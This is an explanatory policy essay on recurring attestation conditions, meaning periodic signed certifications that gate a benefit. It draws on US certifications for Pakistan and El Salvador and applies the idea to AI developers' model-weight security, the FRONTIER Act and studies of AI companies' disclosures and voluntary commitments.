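# Recurring attestations as a condition of AI developers' contracts, computing power and model releases

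## What a recurring attestation condition is

From 1985, US law barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush could not certify this, and the aid stopped, as Robert Hathaway recounts in *Confrontation and Retreat*.

This kind of rule is a recurring attestation condition. Somebody must sign a statement at fixed intervals that some condition holds, and a benefit ends if nobody signs. The signed statement is the attestation, and someone other than the signer relies on it. US statutes call it a certification when an official or a government contractor must make it. A recurring attestation condition has up to seven parts, and the text of the Pakistan rule, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, shows six of them.

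- The attester is the person or body that signs. Here it was the president, writing to the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.
- The subject is the government, company or model that the statement is about. Here it was Pakistan. A company that signs about its own conduct is attester and subject at once.
- The statement is what the signature vouches for. The president had to vouch for a fact, that Pakistan had no device, and also for a forecast, that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its having one.
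- The gated benefit is whatever stops. At first this was assistance in general as well as arms transfers; in 1996 Congress narrowed "assistance" to military assistance and exempted purposes such as peacekeeping and drug control.
- The interval is the time one signature lasts, in this case a single fiscal year.
- The consequence of not signing was that aid and arms sales became illegal.
- The waiver is a legal power to continue the benefit although the condition is not met. The certification clause had none, and Congress added waiver powers only in 1998 and 1999.

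Under a recurring attestation condition, a benefit lapses if officials do nothing, so whoever wants it to continue has to do the work. Most sanctions, by contrast, start when an official finds a breach and acts on it. A statute that uses the word "certify" can work either way. *Presidential Certifications in U.S. Foreign Policy Legislation* (Chinen 1999) cites an antiterrorism provision that forbids arms sales to any country that the president certifies is *not* cooperating fully, so sales continue if the president signs nothing.

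### Who attests about whom

In the oldest and best-documented arrangement, one government attests to another government's conduct. The attesting government has to rely on intelligence and diplomacy, and the other government has usually not agreed to be assessed. Mexico's Congress condemned the yearly American certification of other countries' drug enforcement as an attack on Mexican sovereignty, even though the United States kept certifying Mexico.

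A government official can also sign an attestation that a company meets some condition, which lets the company keep its contract or its permission to sell. The government can have much better access to the facts about a company than about a foreign state, because it can write inspection rights into a contract or a statute but can rarely get them from a foreign state. It may also be one of the company's customers, and so have its own reasons to want the company to meet the condition.

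In the last arrangement, a company attests about itself. The signer knows more than anyone else about the matter and has the most to lose by admitting a problem, so the value of the signature depends heavily on the consequences of lying. A footnote by Chinen describes three effects of the certificates that businesses give each other in ordinary transactions. The formality makes the signer stop and consider, the document is evidence of who represented what, and a false certificate can be grounds for a fraud lawsuit. Certificates signed by presidents also have the first two effects but mostly lack the third, because US courts avoid disputes over foreign policy.

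### Licences, audits, evaluations, commitments and chips

Several other instruments for governing AI developers get mixed up with attestation, partly because laws often combine them.

An attestation is a claim that can be true or false, whereas a licence is a permission. For fiscal years 2012 through 2014, the U.S. Code barred export licences for major defence equipment to Pakistan until the Secretary of State certified, among other things, that Pakistan was still helping to dismantle nuclear supplier networks. The certification was the attestation, and the licence was the exporter's permission to ship.

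In an audit, an outsider examines evidence and writes a report. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending House of Representatives bill on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would require a typical one. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Neither could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The lead auditor would sign to certify the findings, so the audit would produce an attestation. An unfavourable report would not by itself halt anything, so the audit would not be an attestation condition. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the Attorney General could seek penalties for violations.

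A model evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal that would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and other material on request. Deployment would be illegal for developers that did not comply. This condition is strict, but it depends on taking part in the programme, and no named person has to attest that the model passed.

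A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to do something, for which it receives no legal benefit. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works on a voluntary basis with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company that left such an arrangement might harm its reputation.

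Hardware attestation has little in common with the other instruments except the name. A chip measures the software loaded on it, signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends the result to a remote computer, which checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. A customer renting a cloud server can use this to confirm that the server runs the software it is supposed to. No person vouches for the result, which covers only the state of that machine. It could be good evidence for a human attester, but it cannot replace one on questions such as whether a company's staff followed the rules.

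### Why legislatures use it

Laws calling for presidents to certify things date back to the early United States, but they were uncommon in foreign affairs until the 1970s, when Congress began to reassert itself after two decades of mostly deferring to presidents. In 1999 Chinen listed more than one hundred provisions on US foreign policy that called for certification. They covered the use of force, human rights, drugs, terrorism, nuclear proliferation and relations with particular countries, including Angola and Japan.

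In one early example, Congress used a certification requirement to restore the president's discretion while keeping its own rule. In 1962 it ordered presidents to cut off economic aid to any government that seized American property, and did not let them waive the rule. In 1973 it let the president continue the aid if he certified that doing so was important to the national interest.

Chinen finds five purposes behind these requirements, and thinks they serve the two most often mentioned purposes least well. The first is control of the executive. A president who must certify that China has given assurances against spreading nuclear weapons at least has to look into the matter and go on record with the answer. But drafters write loose criteria, and the executive branch gathers the facts that it then judges. Officials also weigh matters that the statute leaves out, such as trade. Congress can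 reverse a certification only by passing a new law or a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In the early 1980s, 29 members of Congress sued over certifications that El Salvador was improving its human rights record, but the judge dismissed that claim because he thought their real dispute was with colleagues who had accepted the certifications.

Chinen judges certification "moderately effective" at its second purpose, influencing the foreign government. His evidence is indirect. He relies on a study of 116 cases in which a country threatened or imposed economic sanctions, which found that in 34% of them the sanctions made at least a modest contribution to a goal that the sanctioning country partly achieved. The study covered sanctions of every kind, so the figure does not show how well certification works. Chinen also reports an objection from Riordan Roett, who testified to Congress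 on drug policy, that traffickers can move their business to countries too important to the United States for it to withhold their attestation. The threat of withholding attestation is therefore weakest against the countries that matter most to the government making it.

The other three purposes concern how Congress and the president get along, and certification does better at them.

- It forces a debate. In 1991 the State Department determined that Peru met human rights standards and announced $95 million in aid. Human rights advocates objected, and at a hearing one congressman came close to calling the administration liars. The two sides eventually agreed to delay $10 million of the military portion.
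- It keeps conflicts small. People argue over whether a certification is accurate, which is a much less dangerous argument than whether Congress may forbid the president to act at all.
- It moves the decision, and the blame for it, to the president. Members of Congress can vote against aid to torturers and leave someone else to decide who counts as one. Occasionally the blame travels the other way: a diplomat facing an angry foreign government can explain that the law ties the administration's hands.

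Chinen worries mainly about cynicism. When a president signs something that most informed people believe is false and faces no consequences, the public learns that the law does not bind him.

This account probably overstates the failures somewhat. Most certifications pass without comment, as Chinen notes, and his examples come from the few that caused disputes. If a government quietly changed course to avoid losing its aid, its certification would look routine, and a study of controversies would miss it. His conclusion that certification controls the executive only weakly is best read as applying to hard cases, where the president badly wants the benefit to continue but the facts don't support certification. People also design safeguards with those cases in mind.

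### The device and AI developers

AI companies already sign statements about themselves to win government contracts and obtain advanced chips, and some rules on releasing models also call for signed statements. However, no statute appears to require a government to attest at regular intervals that a named AI developer or its models are safe.

The FRONTIER Act would not change that. It has sponsors from both parties, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was still in committee and that its chief sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. After the midterm elections, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form AI legislation would take in the new Congress. Even if the bill passed as written, the regular signatures would come from licensed private verifiers. Each of the largest developers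 would hire one in addition to its yearly auditor, and the verifier's lead partner would certify an assessment at least every six months.

Two other provisions resemble recurring attestation conditions but don't fully qualify. Under the first, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, renewed every year. This has nearly every part on the list, since the company files about itself at a fixed interval and a large benefit depends on the filing. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and nothing about safety. The second provision concerns safety and involves a government signature. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a written finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order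 would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. As in the antiterrorism pattern, the model stays in use if the Secretary signs nothing.

Congress could, for example, create the missing arrangement by passing a rule that stops a particular developer's federal contracts unless the Secretary of Commerce certifies to Congress each year that the developer has kept its model weights secure. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and strip out its safeguards.

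| Part | In the model-weights example |
|---|---|
| Attester | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Subject | One named AI developer |
| Statement | The developer has kept its model weights secure |
| Gated benefit | The developer's federal contracts |
| Interval | One year |
| Consequence of not signing | The contracts stop |
| Waiver | None in the basic version |

The example is invented, but its parts are ordinary. Congress has made a cabinet secretary the attester before, in the 2012 rule on arms for Pakistan. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and to report unauthorised access within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A Secretary could use the published protections and the reports when deciding whether to sign. The example also requires an official to give an answer every year, and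 the developer loses money if the official does not.

Chinen's purposes would apply here too, with the Secretary as the executive officer under control and the developer in place of the foreign state. Members of Congress, few of whom can judge a company's computer security, would hand that judgment to someone else, along with the blame for getting it wrong. Roett's objection also applies. If federal agencies had come to depend on the developer's models, a Secretary who declined to sign would cut off the government's own access to them.

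## Choosing who signs, and what an interested party's signature is worth

In the model-weights example, the Secretary of Commerce signs. Congress could instead name someone who knows far more about the developer's security, such as the developer's own head of security, but that person's employer loses its federal contracts if they don't sign. Most choices of attester involve a similar trade-off between knowledge and independence. People mostly learn about an organisation by working for it, selling to it or depending on it, and each of these gives them a reason to want the benefit to continue. An interested attester is one who gains if the benefit continues, whether or not the statement is true.

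Four people could plausibly sign in the example.

- The head of security knows which employees can copy the weights and which alarms the team ignores. Executives can usually overrule or replace this person.
- The chief executive can order repairs, and so can make the statement true. But chief executives mostly know what their staff tell them, and they often own shares in the company.
- The Secretary of Commerce doesn't profit from the contracts, but knows only what the developer hands over and what inspectors find.
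- An outside assessor may have more expertise than the Secretary's staff, but probably sees the company for only a few weeks a year. If the developer chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor also wants next year's work, and experiments on auditors have found that this arrangement changes what they report.

Executives at some developers have this power over safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index also finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. A head of security in that position might sign whatever the executives would tolerate. Congress could require both the head of security and the chief executive to sign, so that the chief executive couldn't later claim that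 nobody had passed on the bad news.

Which party is best informed also depends on the statement. A developer knows how it guards its weights but may not know what customers do with its model. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in a US strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. The armed forces would be best informed about military use, but they would be attesting to their own conduct.

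A government that needs a developer's cooperation is an interested party too. A Secretary whose colleagues rely on the developer's model is under much the same pressure to sign as the developer would be, but knows less. The Secretary would probably ask the developer for a written assurance and sign based on it, leaving Congress with little more than the developer's word.

Pressure can also produce unwarranted refusals to sign. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract. During such a dispute, a government could withhold its signature on an attestation about weight security as leverage, even if the weights were secure.

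### How much a signature should change a reader's mind

A signature is evidence for a statement only if the attester is less likely to sign when the statement is false. If the attester would sign either way, the reader learns nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into a number:

P(true, given a signature) = P(sign if true) × P(true) ÷ [P(sign if true) × P(true) + P(sign if false) × P(false)]

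Suppose that before seeing any signature a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer keeps its weights secure. If the weights are secure, the developer signs 99% of the time, allowing for the odd lawyer who balks at the wording. If they are not secure, it still signs 70% of the time, because some companies don't look hard and others are willing to lie. Then:

(0.99 × 0.8) ÷ (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.792 ÷ 0.932 ≈ 0.85

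Out of 1,000 such developers, 932 would sign, and 140 of those would have insecure weights. A signature therefore raises the reader's confidence that a developer's weights are secure from 80% to 85%, which hardly justifies a statute.

Now suppose the wording and the signer stay the same, but an outsider checks each statement, and the check cuts the chance of a signature on a false statement from 0.7 to 0.1. The probability that a signed statement is true is then 0.792 ÷ 0.812, or about 0.975, and 20 of the 812 signed statements are false.

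| Chance that an insecure developer signs | Chance the weights are secure after a signature | Chance the weights are secure after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 97.5% | 4% |

Refusals carry much more information than signatures here, even without the check, because a developer that gives up its contracts rather than sign has almost certainly found a problem. It is therefore useful to count refusals. In the version without the check, 20% of developers have insecure weights but only about 7% refuse. If nobody ever refuses, either the developers have very few problems or the signatures are worthless, and the signatures alone don't show which.

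All of these inputs are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI developers. A more suspicious reader who starts at 50% ends at 59% without the check and 91% with it. Readers who disagree about the starting point can still agree on the ratio between the two signing rates, which is 1.4 without the check and 9.9 with it. False refusals also lower this ratio. If a Secretary signs for 70% of secure developers because of unrelated quarrels, and also signs for 70% of insecure ones, the signature is no evidence of security.

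### When a false signature pays

Money explains part of the 0.7. Let B be the benefit that a false signature keeps, F the penalty if someone detects the falsehood, and p the chance of detection. An undetected liar keeps B, while a detected one loses B and pays F. Compared with not signing, a false signature pays on average when

(1 − p)B − pF > 0, that is, when p < B ÷ (B + F)

A developer with $2 billion of federal contracts could face a penalty of roughly $6 billion under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, if a court treated the whole contract value as lost and tripled it. The developer would break even on a false signature if the chance of detection were 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25%. If it thinks the chance is 10%, it would expect to gain $1.2 billion on average by signing falsely, and at 40% it would expect to lose $1.2 billion.

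The formula assumes that a developer caught lying forfeits the contract money. If the developer keeps what the government has already paid, the threshold rises to B ÷ F, or 33%.

When detection is unlikely, no realistic penalty is large enough. At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $38 billion to deter a lie worth $2 billion. Raising the chance of detection is usually more practical, and employees are often best placed to do so. Their willingness to speak up depends on how the company treats those who do. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonably well, but judged that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

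The inequality covers only one reason not to lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) lists two others: the expense of faking records and a plain dislike of lying, which some experiments have detected even when lying carried no penalty or expense. The inequality also leaves out four more things that matter for AI developers.

- **Reputation.** A company caught lying to the government may lose private customers as well, which adds to F. This loss is hard to estimate, and it is small if the finding stays secret.
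- **Personal liability.** The company gets B, but a person signs. An executive who risks prosecution may refuse when the company as a whole would gain. Conversely, an executive who plans to sell shares and leave may sign something that will ruin the company later.
- **Self-deception.** Someone who has spent a year building a security system wants to believe that it works. A fine doesn't deter people who are sure they are telling the truth.
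- **Honest ignorance.** A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file exactly as it was, so the developer may have no idea. Penalties help here only if they push the signer to look. A law that punishes only deliberate lies can even reward people for not looking.

Suppose that in the Bayes example the 0.7 consists of 0.3 from liars and 0.4 from people who sincerely believe a false statement. If penalties deterred every liar, the 0.4 would remain, and the chance that the weights were secure, given a signature, would be about 91%. Raising that to 97.5% would take a check that also finds honest mistakes.

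Weighing a signer's gain against the penalty for a generous certification barely works for government attesters. The Secretary's gain is political, and the penalty is close to zero if courts stay out of the matter, as they mostly do in foreign policy.

### Silence as bad news

Economists have a more hopeful argument that a company will tell the truth even if no law requires it to speak. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller, who knows how many are in it, may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits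 the statement, so the seller does best by giving the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently started the same line of work.

On this argument, a developer that publishes nothing about how it guards its weights must have nothing good to report. Developers with decent security would speak up to avoid that suspicion, and those with slightly worse security would follow. Eventually only the worst would stay quiet, so Congress would only need to ban lying.

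The argument depends on several conditions that often fail for AI. One is that buyers can easily check the claim afterwards. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. He treats a claim that the seller won't guarantee as equivalent to silence. "Our model weights are secure" is much closer to the doctor's boast, but a developer could make a claim that is easier to check, such as "Two people must approve every copy of the weights, and the log is open to inspectors."

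Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information, since a seller who never counted the apples can stay silent without hiding anything. And the seller must have no other reason for silence, but a developer has one, because a detailed description of its defences would help a thief.

Finally, buyers have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game where one player had private information and could choose to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and held back bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A procurement officer probably gets very little feedback on what vendors left out.

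Grossman offers a partial remedy for qualities that nobody can check. A buyer can't inspect how well a manufacturer built a car but can easily tell whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can stand in for a guarantee of quality. For model weights, the equivalent might be a bond that the developer forfeits if someone else is found to have its weights. The bond would cover only thefts that are discovered, and a foreign intelligence service would try to hide its theft.

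Without a check or a penalty, a statement is what economists call cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that an informed party in this position will report only a rough range, and that its report can be more precise when the two sides' preferences are closer.

Suppose a developer's security has a true level between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The government wants its trust to match the true level, and the developer wants 10 points more trust than it deserves. If the developer reported an exact number, it would add 10, the government would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then add more. A choice between two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", can work. The government responds with a trust level of 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at exactly 30 would like a trust level of 40, which is equally far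 from both. Developers below 30 therefore prefer 15 and those above prefer 65, so none gains by sending the wrong message. Even a two-way message would fail if the developer wanted 25 extra points.

*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that two sides with identical interests can tell each other everything, while two with directly opposed interests can tell each other nothing useful. The interests of developers and governments partly overlap. Neither wants a hostile state to steal the weights, so a developer in serious trouble may well ask for help. A developer has much less reason to admit that its security is mediocre.

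Real attesters usually face some cost of lying, but not a prohibitive one. Kartik models this case and finds that nearly everyone exaggerates. Readers expect this and mark every claim down, so a company that states its true level looks worse than it is. Companies at the bottom still reveal their true level, because large lies cost too much, while those near the top all make the highest claims. Exaggeration falls as the cost of lying rises. Kartik's example is stock analysts, whose recommendations tend to run high when their firm has an underwriting relationship with the company they are rating.

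A government might rely on rivals to expose an exaggerated claim. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between parties who can offer verifiable information. For other decision-makers, competition is not generally enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A competing developer would be happy to show that another's weights are insecure, but rarely has access to the evidence. A dismissed security engineer might have both access to it and a motive to disclose it.

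### Tests for an interested attester

These arguments lead to a set of conditions that a reader can check before relying on a signature.

| The signature is worth more when | It is worth less when | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider could later prove the statement false | Only the attester will ever know | Name the record that would disprove it, and an outsider who can get that record |
| Lying costs more than it gains | The penalty is small or detection is unlikely | Work out B ÷ (B + F) and compare it with a realistic chance of detection |
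| The attester had to look before signing | The attester can sign without looking | Ask who checked what, and when |
| The attester controls the thing in question | A supplier or customer controls it | Ask whether the attester could fix a problem alone |
| The attester could survive a refusal | A refusal would ruin the attester | Look for past refusals by people in the same position |
| Someone who would gain by exposing a lie can see the evidence | Only allies can see it | Name that person, and check that no contract forbids them to speak |
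| Readers treat a blank or vague answer as bad news | Readers let it pass | Find out what happened to the last attester who left a question blank |

Whether outsiders could prove the statement false matters most. If they never could, p is zero and the size of the penalty is irrelevant. In the model-weights example, a developer that signs a statement about itself does well on control, since it runs its own security, but badly on outside proof unless inspectors can read its access logs. Developers would vary a lot in their ability to survive refusing to sign. A company with mostly private customers could lose its federal contracts and carry on, while a small defence supplier might have to close.

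### What AI companies disclose about themselves

There is very little evidence on false attestation by AI developers. Two studies are fairly relevant because they look at what companies disclose when there is little checking and no penalty.

US state and local governments buy most of their AI systems from private vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, asks vendors to complete a factsheet with 23 open questions on topics such as training data and performance. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scores 39 completed factsheets on a three-point scale for how much they disclose, and reports on interviews with 19 vendors and public officials.

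- On intended use, 16 of the 39 factsheets earned the top score.
- On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".
- On performance, 21 of the 39 gave no results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. None of the evaluations that vendors did report used a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products.

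Vendors had understandable reasons. Several saw the factsheet as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some feared that public-records requests would reveal their methods to competitors. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data it was trained on, so they couldn't have given detailed, truthful answers.

The buyers did little to penalize vendors for withholding information. The coalition mainly checks whether a factsheet is complete, and one official said the technical workings didn't matter as long as the product solved the problem. This is almost the opposite of how Grossman's apple buyer behaves, who assumes the worst about anything a seller leaves out, and as one would expect, vendors disclosed little.

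The study has limits as evidence about attestation. Kuehnert and colleagues scored how much vendors disclosed, but did not check whether the disclosures were true or whether vendors lost contracts over sparse answers. None of the vendors they interviewed had more than 200 employees, so the results may not carry over to the largest AI developers, which have big legal departments and can answer questions about their own models.

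They recommend that the coalition not base any quality certification on factsheets alone, and suggest that governments add independent audits and testing. But they also found the factsheets useful for starting conversations. One city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship". Heavy penalties could discourage such candour. A government could use a short signed statement that carries penalties and a separate, informal exchange that doesn't.

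In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights, and Apple joined in 2024. In the second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

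The average company scored 53%. OpenAI was highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On weight security the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (One passage in the study gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports average 17%.) This commitment had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and only Anthropic showed evidence of an insider-threat programme.

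This measures what companies did after making a promise, and the public evidence for it, rather than false attestation. The companies had not signed statements that their weights were secure on a given date, and the commitments carried no penalty. So the 17% can't be used in the Bayes calculation as the share of developers with secure weights, and the 83% is certainly not a rate of lying. A company with excellent security could score zero by saying nothing about it. Some of the companies mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

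Secrecy probably doesn't explain all of the silence. At least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators without apparent harm. The pattern across indicators also fits the idea that companies volunteer good news, since all 16 reported what their models can do, which helps sell them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor compliance, and recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

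Nobody appears to have scored the 2023 commitments again since then, and later scorings have used different criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' published safety policies from 0 to 100%, with lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", so it measures what companies have written. The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 is broader. Seven outside reviewers used public material and a survey to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came top with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to the index, companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to their safety practice.

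The grades should be discounted somewhat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safeguards.

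The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels, and that some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. This finding depends less on their judgment, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. It matters for any attestation that a developer has followed its own safety policy, because the developer can loosen the policy in March and truthfully sign in December that it complied.

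## Wording the statement so that it can be false

Drafters can also free an attester from accountability by choosing wording so vague that no evidence could show the statement to be false.

### Facts, judgments and forecasts

Chinen points out that Congress has asked presidents to certify very different kinds of things. Under one law, aid depended on whether Afghanistan's government had officially apologised for the death of Adolph Dubs, an American ambassador. Other laws required only a statement of policy, such as that an action was in the national security interest, and many mixed fact, policy and law.

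A drafter can usefully ask what could show the statement to be false, and when. An honest attester can sign any of these wordings even when most of the evidence is against it, but some wordings leave much more room for this than others.

- A checkable fact: "Country X does not possess a nuclear explosive device." An attester can sign this by reading the words closely, since a country that keeps the parts of a bomb in separate buildings arguably possesses no bomb. The attester may also just not know. But the question has an answer, and an assembled device would settle it.
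- A judgment: "Country X is making a significant effort." The attester decides what counts as effort, how much is significant and what to compare it with. If courts convicted no soldiers last year and two this year, that is an improvement, however many people soldiers killed in the meantime. Critics can call the attester generous but can't prove the statement false.
- A forecast: "Aid will reduce the risk that Country X builds a bomb." Nothing that exists on the day of signing can contradict this. If the country builds the bomb anyway, the attester can reply that it would have done so sooner without the aid.

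The Pakistan rule required both a statement of fact and a forecast. Among newer AI rules, the FRONTIER Act's finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" would be a forecast, and a vendor's promise to supply "unbiased AI" is mostly a judgment.

### El Salvador, 1981 to 1983

In the early 1980s El Salvador's government was fighting leftist guerrillas, while its soldiers and right-wing death squads killed civilians in large numbers. *El Salvador* (Storrs, 1983), a briefing for Congress, reports that opponents of military aid put the dead at 30,000. National guardsmen had murdered four American churchwomen in December 1980. President Reagan wanted to send more military aid, but Congress mostly gave him less than he requested and attached a condition.

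Under the *International Security and Development Cooperation Act of 1981*, which became law on 29 December of that year, military aid depended on a presidential certification every six months through fiscal year 1983. The president had to certify that El Salvador's government was:

1. making "a concerted and significant effort" to comply with internationally recognised human rights
2. "achieving substantial control" over all parts of its armed forces, so as to end their indiscriminate torture and murder of citizens
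3. making "continued progress" on economic and political reforms, including land reform
4. committed to holding free elections.

None of these is a plain fact. The first three describe a trend, so an army that was still murdering people could pass as long as the government's control over it was improving. The fourth came closest to something outsiders could check, and nearly 1.5 million people did vote in March 1982, although left-wing groups refused to take part.

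Reagan signed the first certification on 28 January 1982. Seven weeks earlier, a US-trained battalion had killed hundreds of villagers in and around El Mozote. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had printed survivors' accounts the day before he signed. A House subcommittee questioned the decision on 2 February, in a hearing that NPR (1982) carried live. Thomas Enders, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, testified that officials had found no evidence to confirm a systematic massacre. Two embassy officials had gone to investigate but never reached the village.

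Investigators settled whether the massacre had happened when they dug up the victims' remains in 1992, but nobody could settle in the same way whether the government had been making "a concerted and significant effort" in January 1982. The massacre was strong evidence against the claim that the government was gaining control of its army, but a determined official could have accepted every survivor's account and still argued that control was improving.

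Many members of Congress thought the administration was reading the conditions too loosely, and Congress added to the text for each later certification. The sources for these additions are *Public Law 97-233* (1982) and *Public Law 98-53* (1983), and Storrs for the other two certifications.

| Certification | What the president had to certify besides the four conditions |
|---|---|
| January 1982 | Progress in the cases of the murdered American citizens |
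| July 1982 | Since the first certification, good-faith efforts to investigate the murders of six Americans and bring those responsible to justice, and all reasonable steps to investigate the disappearance of the journalist John Sullivan |
| January 1983 | Provisions similar to those of July 1982 |
| July 1983 | Since the third certification, good-faith efforts to investigate the murders, now counted as seven, and to bring all those responsible to justice, and all reasonable steps to investigate the killing of Michael Kline in October 1982 |

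Reagan certified all four times. One of the administration's supporting documents, the *Report on the Situation in El Salvador*, cited tighter government control of the armed forces and progress on land reform, political reform and the churchwomen's case.

The additions helped by naming particular victims and setting a starting date. But "good faith efforts" and "all reasonable steps" are still matters of judgment, and a government can make a good-faith effort for years without convicting anyone. The House passed the 1983 addition by 416 votes to 2, which suggests that members didn't expect it to stop any aid.

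The later certifications had some factual basis. Storrs reports that civilian deaths from political violence fell significantly for a time after El Salvador set up a human rights commission in October 1982, while disappearances continued at about the same rate. An honest official could have given more weight to the deaths than to the disappearances and signed in 1983. Late that year, death squad killings rose again. On 25 November the American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, publicly accused the Salvadoran authorities of failing to act against killers whom the security forces knew well.

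By then the requirement was about to expire, and Congress had passed a bill to extend it for another year. On 30 November 1983 Reagan pocket-vetoed the bill, letting the time for signing run out while Congress was away and could not override him. Secretary of State George Shultz reportedly said afterwards that it would have been "very difficult" to certify in January 1984. Michael Barnes, the bill's sponsor, sued with other members of Congress, arguing that a president could not use a pocket veto during a break between sessions. A federal appeals court agreed. In 1987 the Supreme Court threw the case out without deciding the question, because the extension would have expired in September 1984 anyway.

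Shultz's remark is the best evidence that the vague wording had some force. The administration could interpret "significant effort" very loosely, but perhaps not so loosely as to contradict its own ambassador's speech. It avoided the problem by ending the requirement, which it would not have needed to do if the words had meant nothing, though Reagan may also simply have disliked the restriction.

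Two weeks before the veto, Congress had tried a different kind of condition. A spending law capped military aid at $64.8 million and held back 30% of it, about $19 million, until Salvadoran authorities brought the accused in the churchwomen's case to trial. Anyone could check whether a trial had taken place. In May 1984 a Salvadoran jury convicted five guardsmen. The condition was not the sole cause, since there were other pressures and a judge had already ordered the five to trial in October 1983. The condition was also much narrower than the July 1983 certification, which had covered "all those responsible". Trying the five accused men was enough to release the money, even if nobody investigated who had given the orders.

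Congress could also have kept the decision for itself. In 1984 Representative Gerry Studds proposed barring all military aid to El Salvador unless Congress approved a certification that the country had removed those responsible for the death squads from its forces and met several other conditions. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 622*, the House rejected this by 287 votes to 128. Members who had almost unanimously backed stricter wording were much less willing to take responsibility for deciding whether the conditions had been met.

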